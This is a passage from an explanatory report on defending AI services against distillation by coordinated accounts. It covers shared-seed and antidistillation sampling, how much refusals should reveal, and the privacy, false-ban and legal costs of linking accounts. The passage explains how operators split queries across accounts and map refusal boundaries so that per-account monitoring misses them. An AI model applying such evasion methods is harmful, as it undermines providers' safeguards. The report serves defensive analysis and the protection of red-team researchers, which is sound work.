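where τ is the share of communities that the account has asked about. An account that has covered 80% gets a wrong answer 99.8% of the time. Four accounts that each cover a different 20% get wrong answers only 0.25% of the time, and can simply put their answers together. Xu and colleagues have no per-account change for this kind of output and suggest charging more for revealing queries instead. A refusal is also a category, so the same weakness would apply to someone mapping a refusal boundary.

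### Sharing randomness between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make pooled text less useful without changing the quality of any single answer. The random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words come from a starting value called a seed. Normally, every request gets a new seed. Under this method, LADS, the provider sorts requests into groups by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. The group and the count together determine the seed.

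Every account's third question about fractions therefore gets the same seed. A single account never gets the same seed twice, so its answers vary as they normally would. But when ten accounts each ask a first question on the same subject, their answers come from the same random choices and tend to resemble each other. An operator running all ten accounts therefore learns less than they would from ten independent answers.

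Diao and colleagues express this as the gap between how well a copy performs on its training data and on new material. If *K* accounts each send *T* queries, the upper limit on this gap is normally proportional to 1/√(*KT*). Under LADS, the limit is a term proportional to 1/√(*NT*) plus an error that depends on how similar the questions in each group are. Here *N* is the number of groups that the operator's questions fall into. With 100 accounts and four groups, the first term is five times as large as it would be without LADS. The benefit disappears if the questions fall into as many groups as there are accounts.

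In the text experiments, a large Qwen model answered ten wordings of each problem, which represented requests from separate accounts. Requests in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect sorting. Smaller models then trained on the answers.

| Test and smaller model | Before training | After normal answers | After LADS answers | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
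| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH (harder problems), Llama | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

(For GSM8K, the paper's text gives smaller gains under LADS, of 11.2 and 35.1 percentage points, which don't match the accuracies in its table.)

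The copies still kept more than half of their improvement in every test. The set-up also favoured the defence, because the operator used ten queries on every problem. An operator who asked about ten different problems would get answers with much less in common, and a company that wants a model's general abilities would ask about different problems anyway. In a separate image experiment with 50 accounts, the effect depended heavily on how much randomness the accounts shared. When the shared noise and the sorting accuracy were both set to 70%, a standard measure of error in the copy's pictures rose only from 8.5 to 9.2. With both at 90%, it rose to 21.1.

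"Lossless" applies only to what a single account sees. Two students who paste in the same homework question, each as their first question on the subject, could get the same answer word for word, and their teacher might suspect copying. Researchers who use many accounts to measure how much a model's answers vary would also get misleading results. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers approved access without shared seeds.

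LADS might work better against one kind of boundary mapping than against copying, although nobody appears to have tested this. In the earlier example, 58 accounts each sent the same request once to find out whether a system usually declined it. If all 58 got the same seed, they would get the same reply and learn no more than one account could by sending the request once. To get 58 independent replies, one account would have to send the request 58 times, which monitoring of individual accounts could detect. Shared seeds would not hide a boundary where the system always answers on one side and always declines on the other.

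*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to change a model's choice of words so that other models learn less from its text. A setting controls how much accuracy the provider gives up to do this. Copies trained on the altered text did significantly worse than copies trained on equally accurate text produced by ordinary random sampling. The provider doesn't need to link accounts, because every account gets altered text. Splitting queries among accounts therefore doesn't help an operator, but honest customers also get less accurate answers.

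### How much a refusal should explain

Providers can also reveal less when they decline a request. A refusal that names which of eight policies applied can carry up to three bits of information (2³ = 8) beyond the refusal itself. A group can learn from it which rule the request triggered, and perhaps which layer enforces that rule. Without a stated reason, the group would have to find this out by changing one feature of the request at a time.

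Even the vaguest refusal reveals that the system declined. The halving search over 1,000 positions needs only that information, so it takes ten queries whether or not the refusals include reasons. A provider can make refusals less obvious by giving a safe partial answer instead of a flat refusal. These replies are harder to classify automatically, though a person or another language model that reads them in full can overcome much of that difficulty.

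Honest users lose more from vague refusals, because models also decline some harmless questions that sound harmful. People who get such a refusal need to know whether to reword the question, explain why they are asking or look elsewhere. If they see only a generic message, many will try several versions of the question. This makes their accounts look more like probers' accounts, and the extra traffic makes real probing harder to detect.

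When a provider refuses a request, it can name the broad policy and explain how to ask for a review without identifying the word or detail that triggered the refusal. This gives an honest user most of what they need, but a coordinated group still has to test features one by one to find the trigger. Verified customers in a restricted tier could get a fuller explanation, since their accounts would be harder for an operator to replace.

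## What linking accounts costs users in privacy

Raising the price of accounts and making answers hard to pool will not stop every operator, so providers also try to work out which accounts share one. To do this they have to keep records about all their customers, because they can't know in advance which accounts those will be.

### What a provider keeps, and who reads it

A linking signal is useful only while the provider still has an earlier record to compare it with. Khilar's monitor compares each week's queries with those of the previous four weeks, and it needs older weeks to set its threshold. The throttling test takes 12 weeks. Providers have to keep records longest to recognise an operator who returns after a ban, because they must store the card, device or phone number of an account that no longer exists.

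Providers can also keep suspicious conversations for longer. Under Anthropic's published terms in late 2025, the company would remove a conversation from its systems within 30 days of a consumer deleting it. If its classifiers had flagged the conversation for breaking the rules, it could keep the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven. Under terms like these, a false alarm could keep an innocent person's deleted conversation on file about 24 times as long.

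A provider can sometimes detect coordinated accounts from summaries of their queries and delete the originals. Khilar's monitor reduces a week of each account's queries to 300 sums, and Blacklight keeps 50 hashes for each picture. These summaries are not anonymous, though. If an account sent only one query, its 300 sums depend on that query alone, and anyone with those sums and the provider's software can test whether the account asked a particular question. The sums also don't show investigators whether they have found a homework group or a distillation campaign, so a provider that wants to check its own alarms will keep some of the original queries.

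Published investigations describe individual conversations in detail. In its September report, Anthropic mentions one person's draft grant application and another's internal code and login credentials. Someone at the company, or a model its investigators used, must have read that material.

### Separate accounts with one owner

Many people keep two accounts for reasons unrelated to evading limits. Someone might use an employer's account for spreadsheets and a personal one for questions about cancer treatment. A journalist might do routine work under her own name and research an extremist group under the name she uses to write to its members.

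If both of the journalist's accounts connect from her home address, a provider can correctly link them, and the link harms her because it is correct. The provider then has a record that connects her real name to her assumed one, which neither account did on its own. An employee could read that record, a thief could steal it, or a court could order the provider to hand it over. The employer's account and the personal account may also fall under different contracts, so linking them joins records that the provider collected under different promises.

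A provider can limit this harm without giving up linking. It can compare only accounts that have already done something suspicious, store the result in an investigation file instead of merging the customer profiles, and delete the link when the investigation ends. The journalist's accounts would then stay separate unless one of them came under suspicion.

### Linking people by what they write

What people write may link their accounts even if they use a different device and address for each. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match accounts on public websites by their owners' writing. One model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, such as a job, a city or a hobby. An embedding search then finds the accounts with the most similar summaries, and a more capable model picks the most likely match or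 returns none. The system ranks its matches by confidence so it can drop the doubtful ones.

In the first test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They chose people who had publicly linked their two accounts, and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. In the other two tests, they split individual Reddit users' activity in two and tried to match the halves.

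| What the system had to match | Candidates | True matches found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third |
| Film comments in a general and in specialised Reddit communities | 9,781 | 2.8% |

In the LinkedIn test, an older statistical method found 0.1% of the matches at the same precision, and the embedding search alone found 4.4%. A separate run that varied the number of candidates gave a lower figure for the full pool, 33.0%. When the researchers accepted 90% precision, that run found 68.3% of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000, so people were only a little harder to identify in a much larger pool.

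The film test is closer to the case of someone who keeps two parts of their life separate, because the system was given only film reviews. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of people who mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who mentioned at least ten. An account used only for medical questions and another used only for spreadsheets might share very few details, but each shared detail makes a match more likely.

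All of these figures assume that everyone has a match to find, whereas most accounts at an AI provider presumably have no second account. Lermen and colleagues account for this with

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*).

Here π is the share of people who have a match, *d* is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, *w* is the share of them it matches to the wrong account, and *f* is the share of people without a match for whom the system names somebody anyway. They estimate from the Reddit comments that the system could still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had one. That requires *f* to be at most about one in a million. They tested about 5,000 people without a match, and a single wrong guess among them at that setting would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. The estimate therefore depends on the system having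 made no such mistake in a fairly small sample.

The people in these tests may also be easier to match than most. People who publicly link their profiles have little reason to guard what they write, and two halves of one Reddit account are more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

Conversations with an AI system can also give clues to a person's identity. Anthropic's software interviewed scientists about their work, and Anthropic published the interviews with some details redacted. In a further test, an agent with web access read these interviews and proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers judged nine of the names correct but couldn't confirm them. They used the same kind of agent on the forum profiles, where each search cost $1 to $4. At that price, running one search on each of the 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba would cost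 at most $100,000.

This method would probably be of little use to a provider against distillation. It relies more on what people reveal about themselves than on their style, and an account that sends generated mathematics problems reveals nothing personal. The method would presumably link a patient's two accounts more easily than two accounts in a distillation campaign.

### The leak from a shared log

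Monitoring across accounts can also reveal something about one customer to another. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with Blacklight, which rejects a picture if anyone has already sent a nearly identical one. If a user submits a copy of a picture and Blacklight rejects it, somebody has probably sent it before. Without the monitor, the classifier's reply would not depend on what other people had sent.

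Researchers playing the part of ordinary users sent 1,000 small pictures to a classifier protected by Blacklight. Then, playing a curious user, they submitted those pictures and 1,000 that nobody had sent. Blacklight rejected all of the first group and none of the second, so the curious user could tell exactly which of the 2,000 pictures other users had sent.

The method can only confirm a guess, and it doesn't identify who sent the picture. Its matches also become less reliable when most guesses are wrong. Finding no errors in 1,000 trials would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a snooper who tried 10,000 pictures, one of them correct, would get about 30 false matches alongside the true one. With text, a match on a common homework question would reveal almost nothing, but a match on an unpublished press release or a description of one person's illness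 could reveal a great deal.

Checking each account separately would remove the leak, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that such a monitor would not work against Sybil accounts. They also suggest, but did not test, having the provider reject a picture only after receiving a random number *T* of similar ones. Suppose *T* is between 1 and 10 and stays the same for a picture and its near-copies. The snooper can keep submitting the picture, because those submissions count too. The first rejection comes at submission *T* + 1 if nobody else has sent the picture, and at submission *T* if one other person has.

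If someone else has already sent the picture, the first try is rejected one time in ten, and that rejection proves they sent it. A first rejection on any try from the second to the tenth is equally likely whether or not someone else has sent the picture, so it reveals nothing. The drawback is that a real attacker gets up to nine more queries before the first rejection. The protection is also weaker for a picture that several people have sent.

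The leak depends on how the monitor responds as well as on what it stores. Khilar's monitor analyzes a week of traffic and doesn't change the reply to any single query, so a snooper can learn much less from it. The shared seeds described in the previous section avoid the problem because each seed depends only on the account's own earlier requests. But one monitor in Sun and colleagues' study kept a single record for all accounts, and it would leak in much the same way as Blacklight. A user whose request for the last piece of a split task was blocked could infer that other people had already asked for the rest.

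### People who never chose the provider

When a relay forwards its customers' requests, a provider that investigates the relay ends up reading those customers' data. Anthropic found that one person, whom it judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse footage from hundreds of cameras showing a single individual in Chengdu and say whether that individual was behaving abnormally. The individual had not chosen to use any AI service, but Moonshot's diversion of the request made this material visible to Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

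DeepSeek's relayed traffic included working credentials for a Russian government database and requests from engineers building a police system that compared people's movements with records under their national ID numbers. The conversations that Xiaomi replayed to Claude were in at least a dozen languages and contained the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people. Many of these conversations had reached Xiaomi's models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic had no indication that they included Americans' data.

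The relays caused the first exposure. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told reporters it would be "a large privacy scandal" if his company or a competitor did the same, according to NDTV Profit. Moonshot declined to comment, and China's Commerce Ministry had recently said accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". Relays that sell access openly can also expose their customers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes proxy services that collect their users' requests and sell the logs.

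An investigation then exposes the same people's data a second time, to the provider's staff and perhaps to anyone the provider shares evidence with. Without an investigation, though, these customers would probably not have learned where their data was going. A provider can reduce the second exposure by searching relayed traffic mainly for technical evidence of the route and removing personal details before an investigator reads it. Telling the customers is harder because the provider has no account or contact details for them, only what they wrote.

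### Analysis that reports only aggregates

A provider can look for coordinated activity without having its staff read individual conversations. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model notes the subject of each conversation, the tool groups similar notes, and a model writes a summary of each group that leaves out private details. Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, because a summary of three people's requests might identify them.

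That safeguard depends on different accounts belonging to different people. If the minimum were 25 accounts, a person with 30 could meet it alone, and the summary would present one person's interests as those of a group. The minimum would also hide a campaign that used only ten accounts.

In 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating spam meant to rank highly in search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the pattern across the accounts did, and Anthropic removed them. To do so, it needed a way to trace the group back to individual accounts. If a summary shows only that 50 accounts are asking for similar mathematics problems, a reviewer can't tell which accounts they are or whether they belong to students in the same class.

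A provider can still limit when its analysts trace a group back to individual accounts. It could encrypt the list of accounts behind each group, require a second person's approval to open it, and record who opened it and why. Analysts would then see patterns across the whole service but identities only in the groups they chose to investigate. This protects most customers from casual browsing by staff, but it does little for an innocent group that looks like a coordinated campaign.

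### Sharing evidence and storing identity documents

Companies and governments can combine records held by different providers. In its September report, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with industry partners and authorities "where appropriate". eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the US agencies' advisory covered millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Each model comes from a different company, so the evidence presumably came from all four.

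Someone who uses one company's model at work and another's for medical questions loses that separation if the two companies exchange phone numbers or home addresses. Hashing the phone numbers first gives little protection, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and a recipient can hash them all to find the matches. A technique called *private set intersection* reveals less. Each company encrypts its own list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which encrypts it again with its own key. The order of encryption doesn't change the result, so entries on both lists come out identical, and the companies learn which entries they share without seeing the rest.

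Sharing technical traces, such as the wording of an extraction prompt or the address of a relay's server, usually exposes fewer people than sharing customer records. Sharing with a government adds another risk, because the government may use the evidence for purposes unrelated to model copying. For example, an intelligence service would be interested in the Russian credentials and the Chinese camera footage in Anthropic's logs whether or not anyone was distilling Claude.

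Identity checks create a more sensitive store of data. Anthropic can require a check when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. If the provider in the example at the start of this report required a passport and a photograph from every flagged account, it would collect the documents of 19 innocent people. People can replace a stolen card number but not their face. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photographs by breaching a company that handled its customer support. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping only the result of each check and having the documents deleted.

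### The case for linking

Refusing to link accounts also causes harm, some of it to innocent people. If a criminal steals a customer's API key, the customer wants the provider to notice that a stranger is using it. Anthropic's relay investigation showed the customers of three companies that their requests might have gone somewhere they hadn't agreed to.

The alternatives to linking accounts can also intrude on more people. In Sun and colleagues' study, a monitor without information about who pooled the answers could stop every split task only by also blocking innocent requests. A provider that can't link suspicious accounts might ask every customer for identification. A service with a million customers would then collect a million documents to deal with perhaps a few thousand fraudulent accounts.

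These arguments support linking accounts after a specific sign of abuse, but they are a much weaker defence of keeping a permanent map of which accounts belong to whom. Comparing payment cards among accounts that sent the same extraction prompt affects a few thousand people, most of whom gave the provider a reason to investigate, while a permanent map affects every user, including journalists.

### What European law requires

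The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) draws a similar distinction. A company may process personal data without consent if the processing is necessary for a legitimate interest that people's rights and interests don't outweigh. The regulation's introductory text recognises preventing fraud as such an interest, but only for processing that is "strictly necessary". Using stolen cards or false identities counts as fraud. A customer who gives real details, pays, and then distils the model breaches the contract but does not obviously commit fraud, so the provider would have to rely on another interest, such as protecting its business.

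The principle of data minimisation limits the provider to the data it needs for its purpose, and another rule limits how long it may keep that data. If a shared payment card is enough to link two accounts, the provider would find it hard to justify also comparing their owners' medical questions. Health data and facial data used to identify someone have stronger protection, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify using them. A provider may ask for explicit consent to a face scan, but that consent must be freely given, and it may not count as free if refusing means losing the account.

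The GDPR also covers the relay cases, at least for people in the EU. A company that obtains personal data from someone else normally has to tell the person the data describes. It is exempt if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a provider that has only a stranger's name in a forwarded prompt could plausibly claim that exemption.

A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, applies when a company reads information from somebody's device, even if the information is not personal. It requires consent unless reading the information is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. In guidelines from October 2024, the EU's data protection authorities said the directive also covers software that processes information on the device and sends back the result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an exception for keeping a requested service secure.

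A 2026 dispute shows why a provider's access to users' devices matters. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that a Reddit user discovered Anthropic's programming tool had been checking whether people who used a proxy were in China or connected to a Chinese AI laboratory. The check, which began with a version released on April 2, compared the computer's time zone with two Chinese settings, among other things. It hid the result in barely noticeable changes to the instructions that the tool sent to the model. An Anthropic developer said publicly that the check was an experiment meant to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. Anthropic began to remove it after protests.

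If the check ran on computers in the EU, Anthropic would have needed either users' consent or a convincing argument that the tool couldn't work properly without the check. Users couldn't have given informed consent to a check they didn't know about. Anthropic had a practical reason to keep it secret, because an operator who knew about it could change a computer's time zone in seconds. For the same reason, the check would have worked best on people who weren't trying to hide, including ordinary programmers who had kept their computers on Chinese time.

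## False accusations, appeals and proportionate responses

Linking accounts slightly reduces many people's privacy and does much more harm to anyone the provider wrongly treats as part of a coordinated group. When colluders are rare, most of the people the provider flags can be independent users.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 collude, and a detector catches 90% of the colluding accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 colluding accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that really collude, is about 8% (900/10,890).

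With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag 999 innocent users and its precision would be 47%. The provider quoted in Khilar's follow-up preprint claims a rate below 0.1%. To reach 99% precision, the detector could flag only about nine innocent accounts in a million. To confirm that a detector is this accurate, a provider would have to test it on more than 300,000 accounts known to be innocent without a single false alarm.

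A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If it confirms 90% of the flagged colluders and wrongly confirms 1% of the flagged innocent accounts, 810 colluders and about 100 innocent accounts remain, and precision rises to 89%. But many of the innocent accounts may belong to classes and company teams, whose members also share network addresses. If an address check wrongly confirmed 10% of the innocent accounts, about 1,000 would remain and precision would be only 45%.

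Tests that compare pairs of accounts can look far more accurate than they are. Among the roughly 500 billion pairs on this service, a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a billion still produces about 500 false links. If one operator runs all 1,000 colluding accounts, those accounts form 499,500 pairs. Finding them all would make about 99.9% of the test's links correct. But the 500 false links would involve up to 1,000 innocent accounts, so if the provider banned every linked account, about half of those banned would be innocent.

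### Who is likely to be grouped by mistake

Researchers have measured the risk for some innocent groups, while for others it is only plausible.

| Group | What its members share | Evidence of wrongful grouping |
|---|---|---|
| People who run a benchmark from several accounts | Test questions | Khilar's monitors flagged simulated runs about as often as distillation |
| Company teams with automatic failover | Work that moves between accounts | Khilar's throttling test flagged most simulated teams |
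| People behind a shared address | A network address | Websites that use Cloudflare limited such addresses more often, but nobody has published figures for AI services |
| Customers of relays and resellers | The accounts that carry their requests | Anthropic found their requests on fraudulent accounts, but hasn't said how many customers lost access |
| Safety researchers | Prompts that resemble a campaign's | Their methods overlapped with a real campaign's, but there is no report of bans |
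| Students in one class | Questions and deadlines | Plausible |
| Users of one application | A built-in prompt | Plausible |
| Readers of one published prompt | The prompt | Plausible |

Independent users of the same application could be mistaken for coordinated accounts. Anthropic's description of distillation includes an example prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with transparent reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that such a prompt may seem benign on its own, and says the warning sign is that variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A popular spreadsheet add-on could put a similar prompt before every question its customers ask. If customers connected the add-on to their own API accounts, the provider would see similar numbers of prompts and accounts, and would need separate evidence of coordination.

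Safety researchers can resemble colluders even more closely. In July, according to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers testing the protection of hidden reasoning had a company's weaker model write out a leading model's encrypted reasoning. The operators in OpenAI's case did much the same between conversations, so a detector that checked only for this technique could not have distinguished the two groups.

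### What ban and appeal figures show

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article on a site for programmers, gives the appeal figures for that earlier period. Anthropic (2025) gave the ban and appeal figures for the second half of 2024.

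| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

(In the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.)

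It would be a mistake to conclude that 99.6% of the bans in 2026 were correct. Some wrongly banned people never appeal, and reviewers sometimes reject appeals they should accept. If every reversal corrected a real mistake,

number of wrongful bans = reversals / (*a* × *r*),

where *a* is the share of wrongly banned people who appeal and *r* is the share of their appeals that succeed. Anthropic doesn't publish either number, and the answer depends heavily on them:

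| Wrongly banned people who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |

Someone with a free account may find it easier to open another than to appeal, although opening a new account after a ban can look like evasion. Anthropic requires people to log in with the banned account to reach its appeal form. Operators who create thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal each ban, so a surge in fake accounts would lower the share of bans reversed even if the detector made the same number of mistakes as before.

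The share of successful appeals against Anthropic's bans roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. This may be because Anthropic made more mistakes, its reviewers became more lenient, or a larger share of the people who appealed were innocent. The totals cover bans for all reasons, including misuse and use from unsupported countries, so they don't measure how often Anthropic mistakes innocent people for a coordinated group.

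A random audit would give a better estimate of the error rate. A provider could select 1,000 bans, whether or not they were appealed, and ask reviewers to judge the evidence again without knowing the original decision. If they found ten mistakes, the error rate would probably be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The audit would still miss mistakes that don't show up in the provider's records, such as a ban based on a shared card with an innocent explanation, unless reviewers also contacted some account holders.

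OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* overview page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI files its European moderation data in separate spreadsheets. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these spreadsheets count warnings as suspensions of service and may record several actions for one piece of content. Treating the suspension total as the number of people banned would therefore overstate how many were banned.

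Reversal rates on other services aren't a simple standard either. The European Commission says that online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users have appealed since the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply. That is almost three times Anthropic's latest rate, but the total includes decisions about individual posts, where the user and the reviewer can both see the disputed material. In a dispute about linked accounts, the user may not know what the evidence is.

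Little is public about individual cases. The article for programmers mentions unverified reports of whole companies losing access to Claude. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, so wrongful bans are probably common in absolute terms, though Anthropic doesn't describe the cases.

### The right to reasons and an appeal

In the European Union, a banned user's rights depend partly on the type of service the provider offers. EMR (2022), a German media-law institute, explains that Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they restrict someone. Article 20, on internal complaints, and Article 21, on independent dispute settlement, apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' information available to the public. Article 20 also forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated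 means alone.

A private chatbot conversation doesn't fit the definition of a platform well because nobody publishes it, but a public catalogue of user-made chatbots fits better. OpenAI's cover letter covers both, along with ChatGPT's search function, a developer forum and a video service, and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It does not list the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law, without listing them. A person who loses a chat account may therefore have a right to complain, but a developer who loses API access has much less reason to expect one.

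In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced on August 31, 2026, that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to users' fundamental rights, among other things. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function and that it remains unsettled whether ordinary chat is covered. Even if regulators treat chat as part of the same system, these duties concern risks across the whole service and don't give a banned user a new right of appeal.

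Article 17 applies only when a provider acts because the information a user supplied is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. Banning linked accounts for sending extraction prompts seems to qualify, but banning them for using a stolen card or reselling access may not.

Where Article 17 applies, the provider must give reasons for a restriction without waiting for the user to ask. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, describes how the social network X hid the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, from its search suggestions. Mekić had criticised a proposed EU law on child abuse material, and X's automated system wrongly flagged his post as possibly involving such abuse. X eventually admitted the error. An Amsterdam court ruled in July 2024 that X should have explained the restriction on its own initiative, and rejected X's argument that this would be disproportionate.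 OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users of its reasons (*Transparency & content moderation*, 2026), but it must do so if Article 17 covers the restriction.

The GDPR applies to personal data on any of these services, including data in an individual's API account. Article 22 generally gives people the right not to face decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A provider can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, for example, but must then let people ask for human intervention and contest the result. Losing a chatbot used for recipes is probably not significant enough, but losing an account that a freelance programmer's income depends on might be. A corporate customer has no rights of its own under Article 22, although its employees may.

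It is unclear how much human involvement would satisfy Article 22 when a provider bans a network. An employee who approves a list of 5,000 linked accounts may have examined the method and a few examples, but not the evidence against each person. At ten minutes per account, reviewing each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would have taken 1.9 million hours, or about 1,900 people working full time for six months. Reviewing the 398,000 appeals at the same rate would have taken about 66 people, so careful human review is much more practical after an appeal than before every ban.

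Mekić also used the GDPR to demand the data behind his restriction. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that a court ordered X to explain which factors its automated system had considered. X then released heavily redacted internal moderation notes. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and rejected most of X's reasons for secrecy. X had argued that the details could help people evade its systems, but the court wanted a concrete reason for each kind of information. It let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could use them to learn how fast X's systems responded.

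An AI provider could make a similar argument about the timing differences it uses to link accounts. It would find it harder to justify refusing to say whether a ban relied on payment, network or query data. The provider would also have to protect the other account holders, since telling a user "your card matches this person's account" would reveal that person's information.

Independent dispute-settlement bodies also have trouble getting evidence. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs in the vast majority of account-suspension cases. A reviewer of a linked-account ban would need information about the other accounts as well.

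### Protection for independent researchers

An appeal may be decided too late to help a researcher whose study depends on continuous access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. They argued that fear of legal action or suspension discourages independent testing, and that companies' own research programmes cannot fully replace it because the companies choose who takes part.

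Coordinated research especially needs the promise about accounts. An audit that compares how a model treats users of different ages or countries may require dozens of accounts that all send the same questions. Researchers could register those accounts in advance, but the provider would then know which ones belonged to auditors and could treat them differently. To avoid this, a university or another independent organisation could hold the list, and the provider would ask whether an account was on it only after flagging that account. The organisation would have to check applicants carefully to keep operators off the list.

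In the July case, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attacks then stopped working. That is a good result for disclosure of a specific weakness, but it isn't a general promise about researchers' accounts. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that, because ChatGPT is designated under the DSA, approved researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and others can use what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That could let researchers study patterns of wrongful bans without probing the model themselves, but it doesn't protect the accounts of researchers who do probe it.

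### Choosing a response

Providers can respond in several ways short of a ban, and these differ in how much they harm innocent users and hinder people who run coordinated accounts.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Effect on an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Closer examination of their conversations, usually without their knowledge | None until the provider takes another step |
| Slowing | Delays, and possibly failed automated jobs | Lower output, unless the work moves to other accounts |
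| Asking for verification | Time, private documents, and loss of access for anyone who can't comply | The need for a person or document for each account |
| Restricting a feature | Loss of one function | Loss of the material the campaign wants, if the provider picks the right feature |
| Banning | Loss of the account and interruption of work | Loss of one account, which may cost little to replace |

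A ban harms an innocent user more than an operator with thousands of accounts, who may hardly notice losing one. Providers can avoid some of this harm. Anthropic, for example, lets consumers it has banned for misuse log in to export their data.

A provider can compare the harm of acting with the harm of doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that an account colludes, *L* the harm that a response would prevent if it does, and *C* the harm to the user if it doesn't. The response is worthwhile on average if

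*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

In the example at the start of this section, the detector flagged about 11 innocent users for every colluder. Banning everyone it flagged would be worthwhile only if stopping one colluder prevented more than 11 times as much harm as a wrongful ban causes. Slowing the accounts for a few days has a much smaller *C*, so weaker evidence can justify it.

Waiting for a review also gives real abusers more time. An account sending 26 requests a day, the average in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba, would send about 80 more during a three-day review. A distiller gains almost nothing from 80 answers, but a network of 25,000 such accounts would collect about two million, or 7% of the total in the letter. Slowing the whole network by half during the review would prevent about a million of those requests. When a criminal is using a stolen API key to attack other organisations,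 even an hour's delay may be too long, so it is reasonable to suspend the key at once, and its owner would probably agree.

Many users who fail verification may be innocent. Suppose the provider asked all 10,890 flagged users, 900 of them colluders, to verify themselves, and 90% of the innocent users did so but only 5% of the colluders. The users who failed would include 855 colluders and 999 innocent people who had missed the message, lacked a suitable document or refused to send one. If the provider banned everyone who failed, more than half of the bans would be wrong. It could reduce the harm by limiting these accounts' access to the features the campaign was using, and banning them only if it found other evidence.

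### When evidence about a group is evidence about its members

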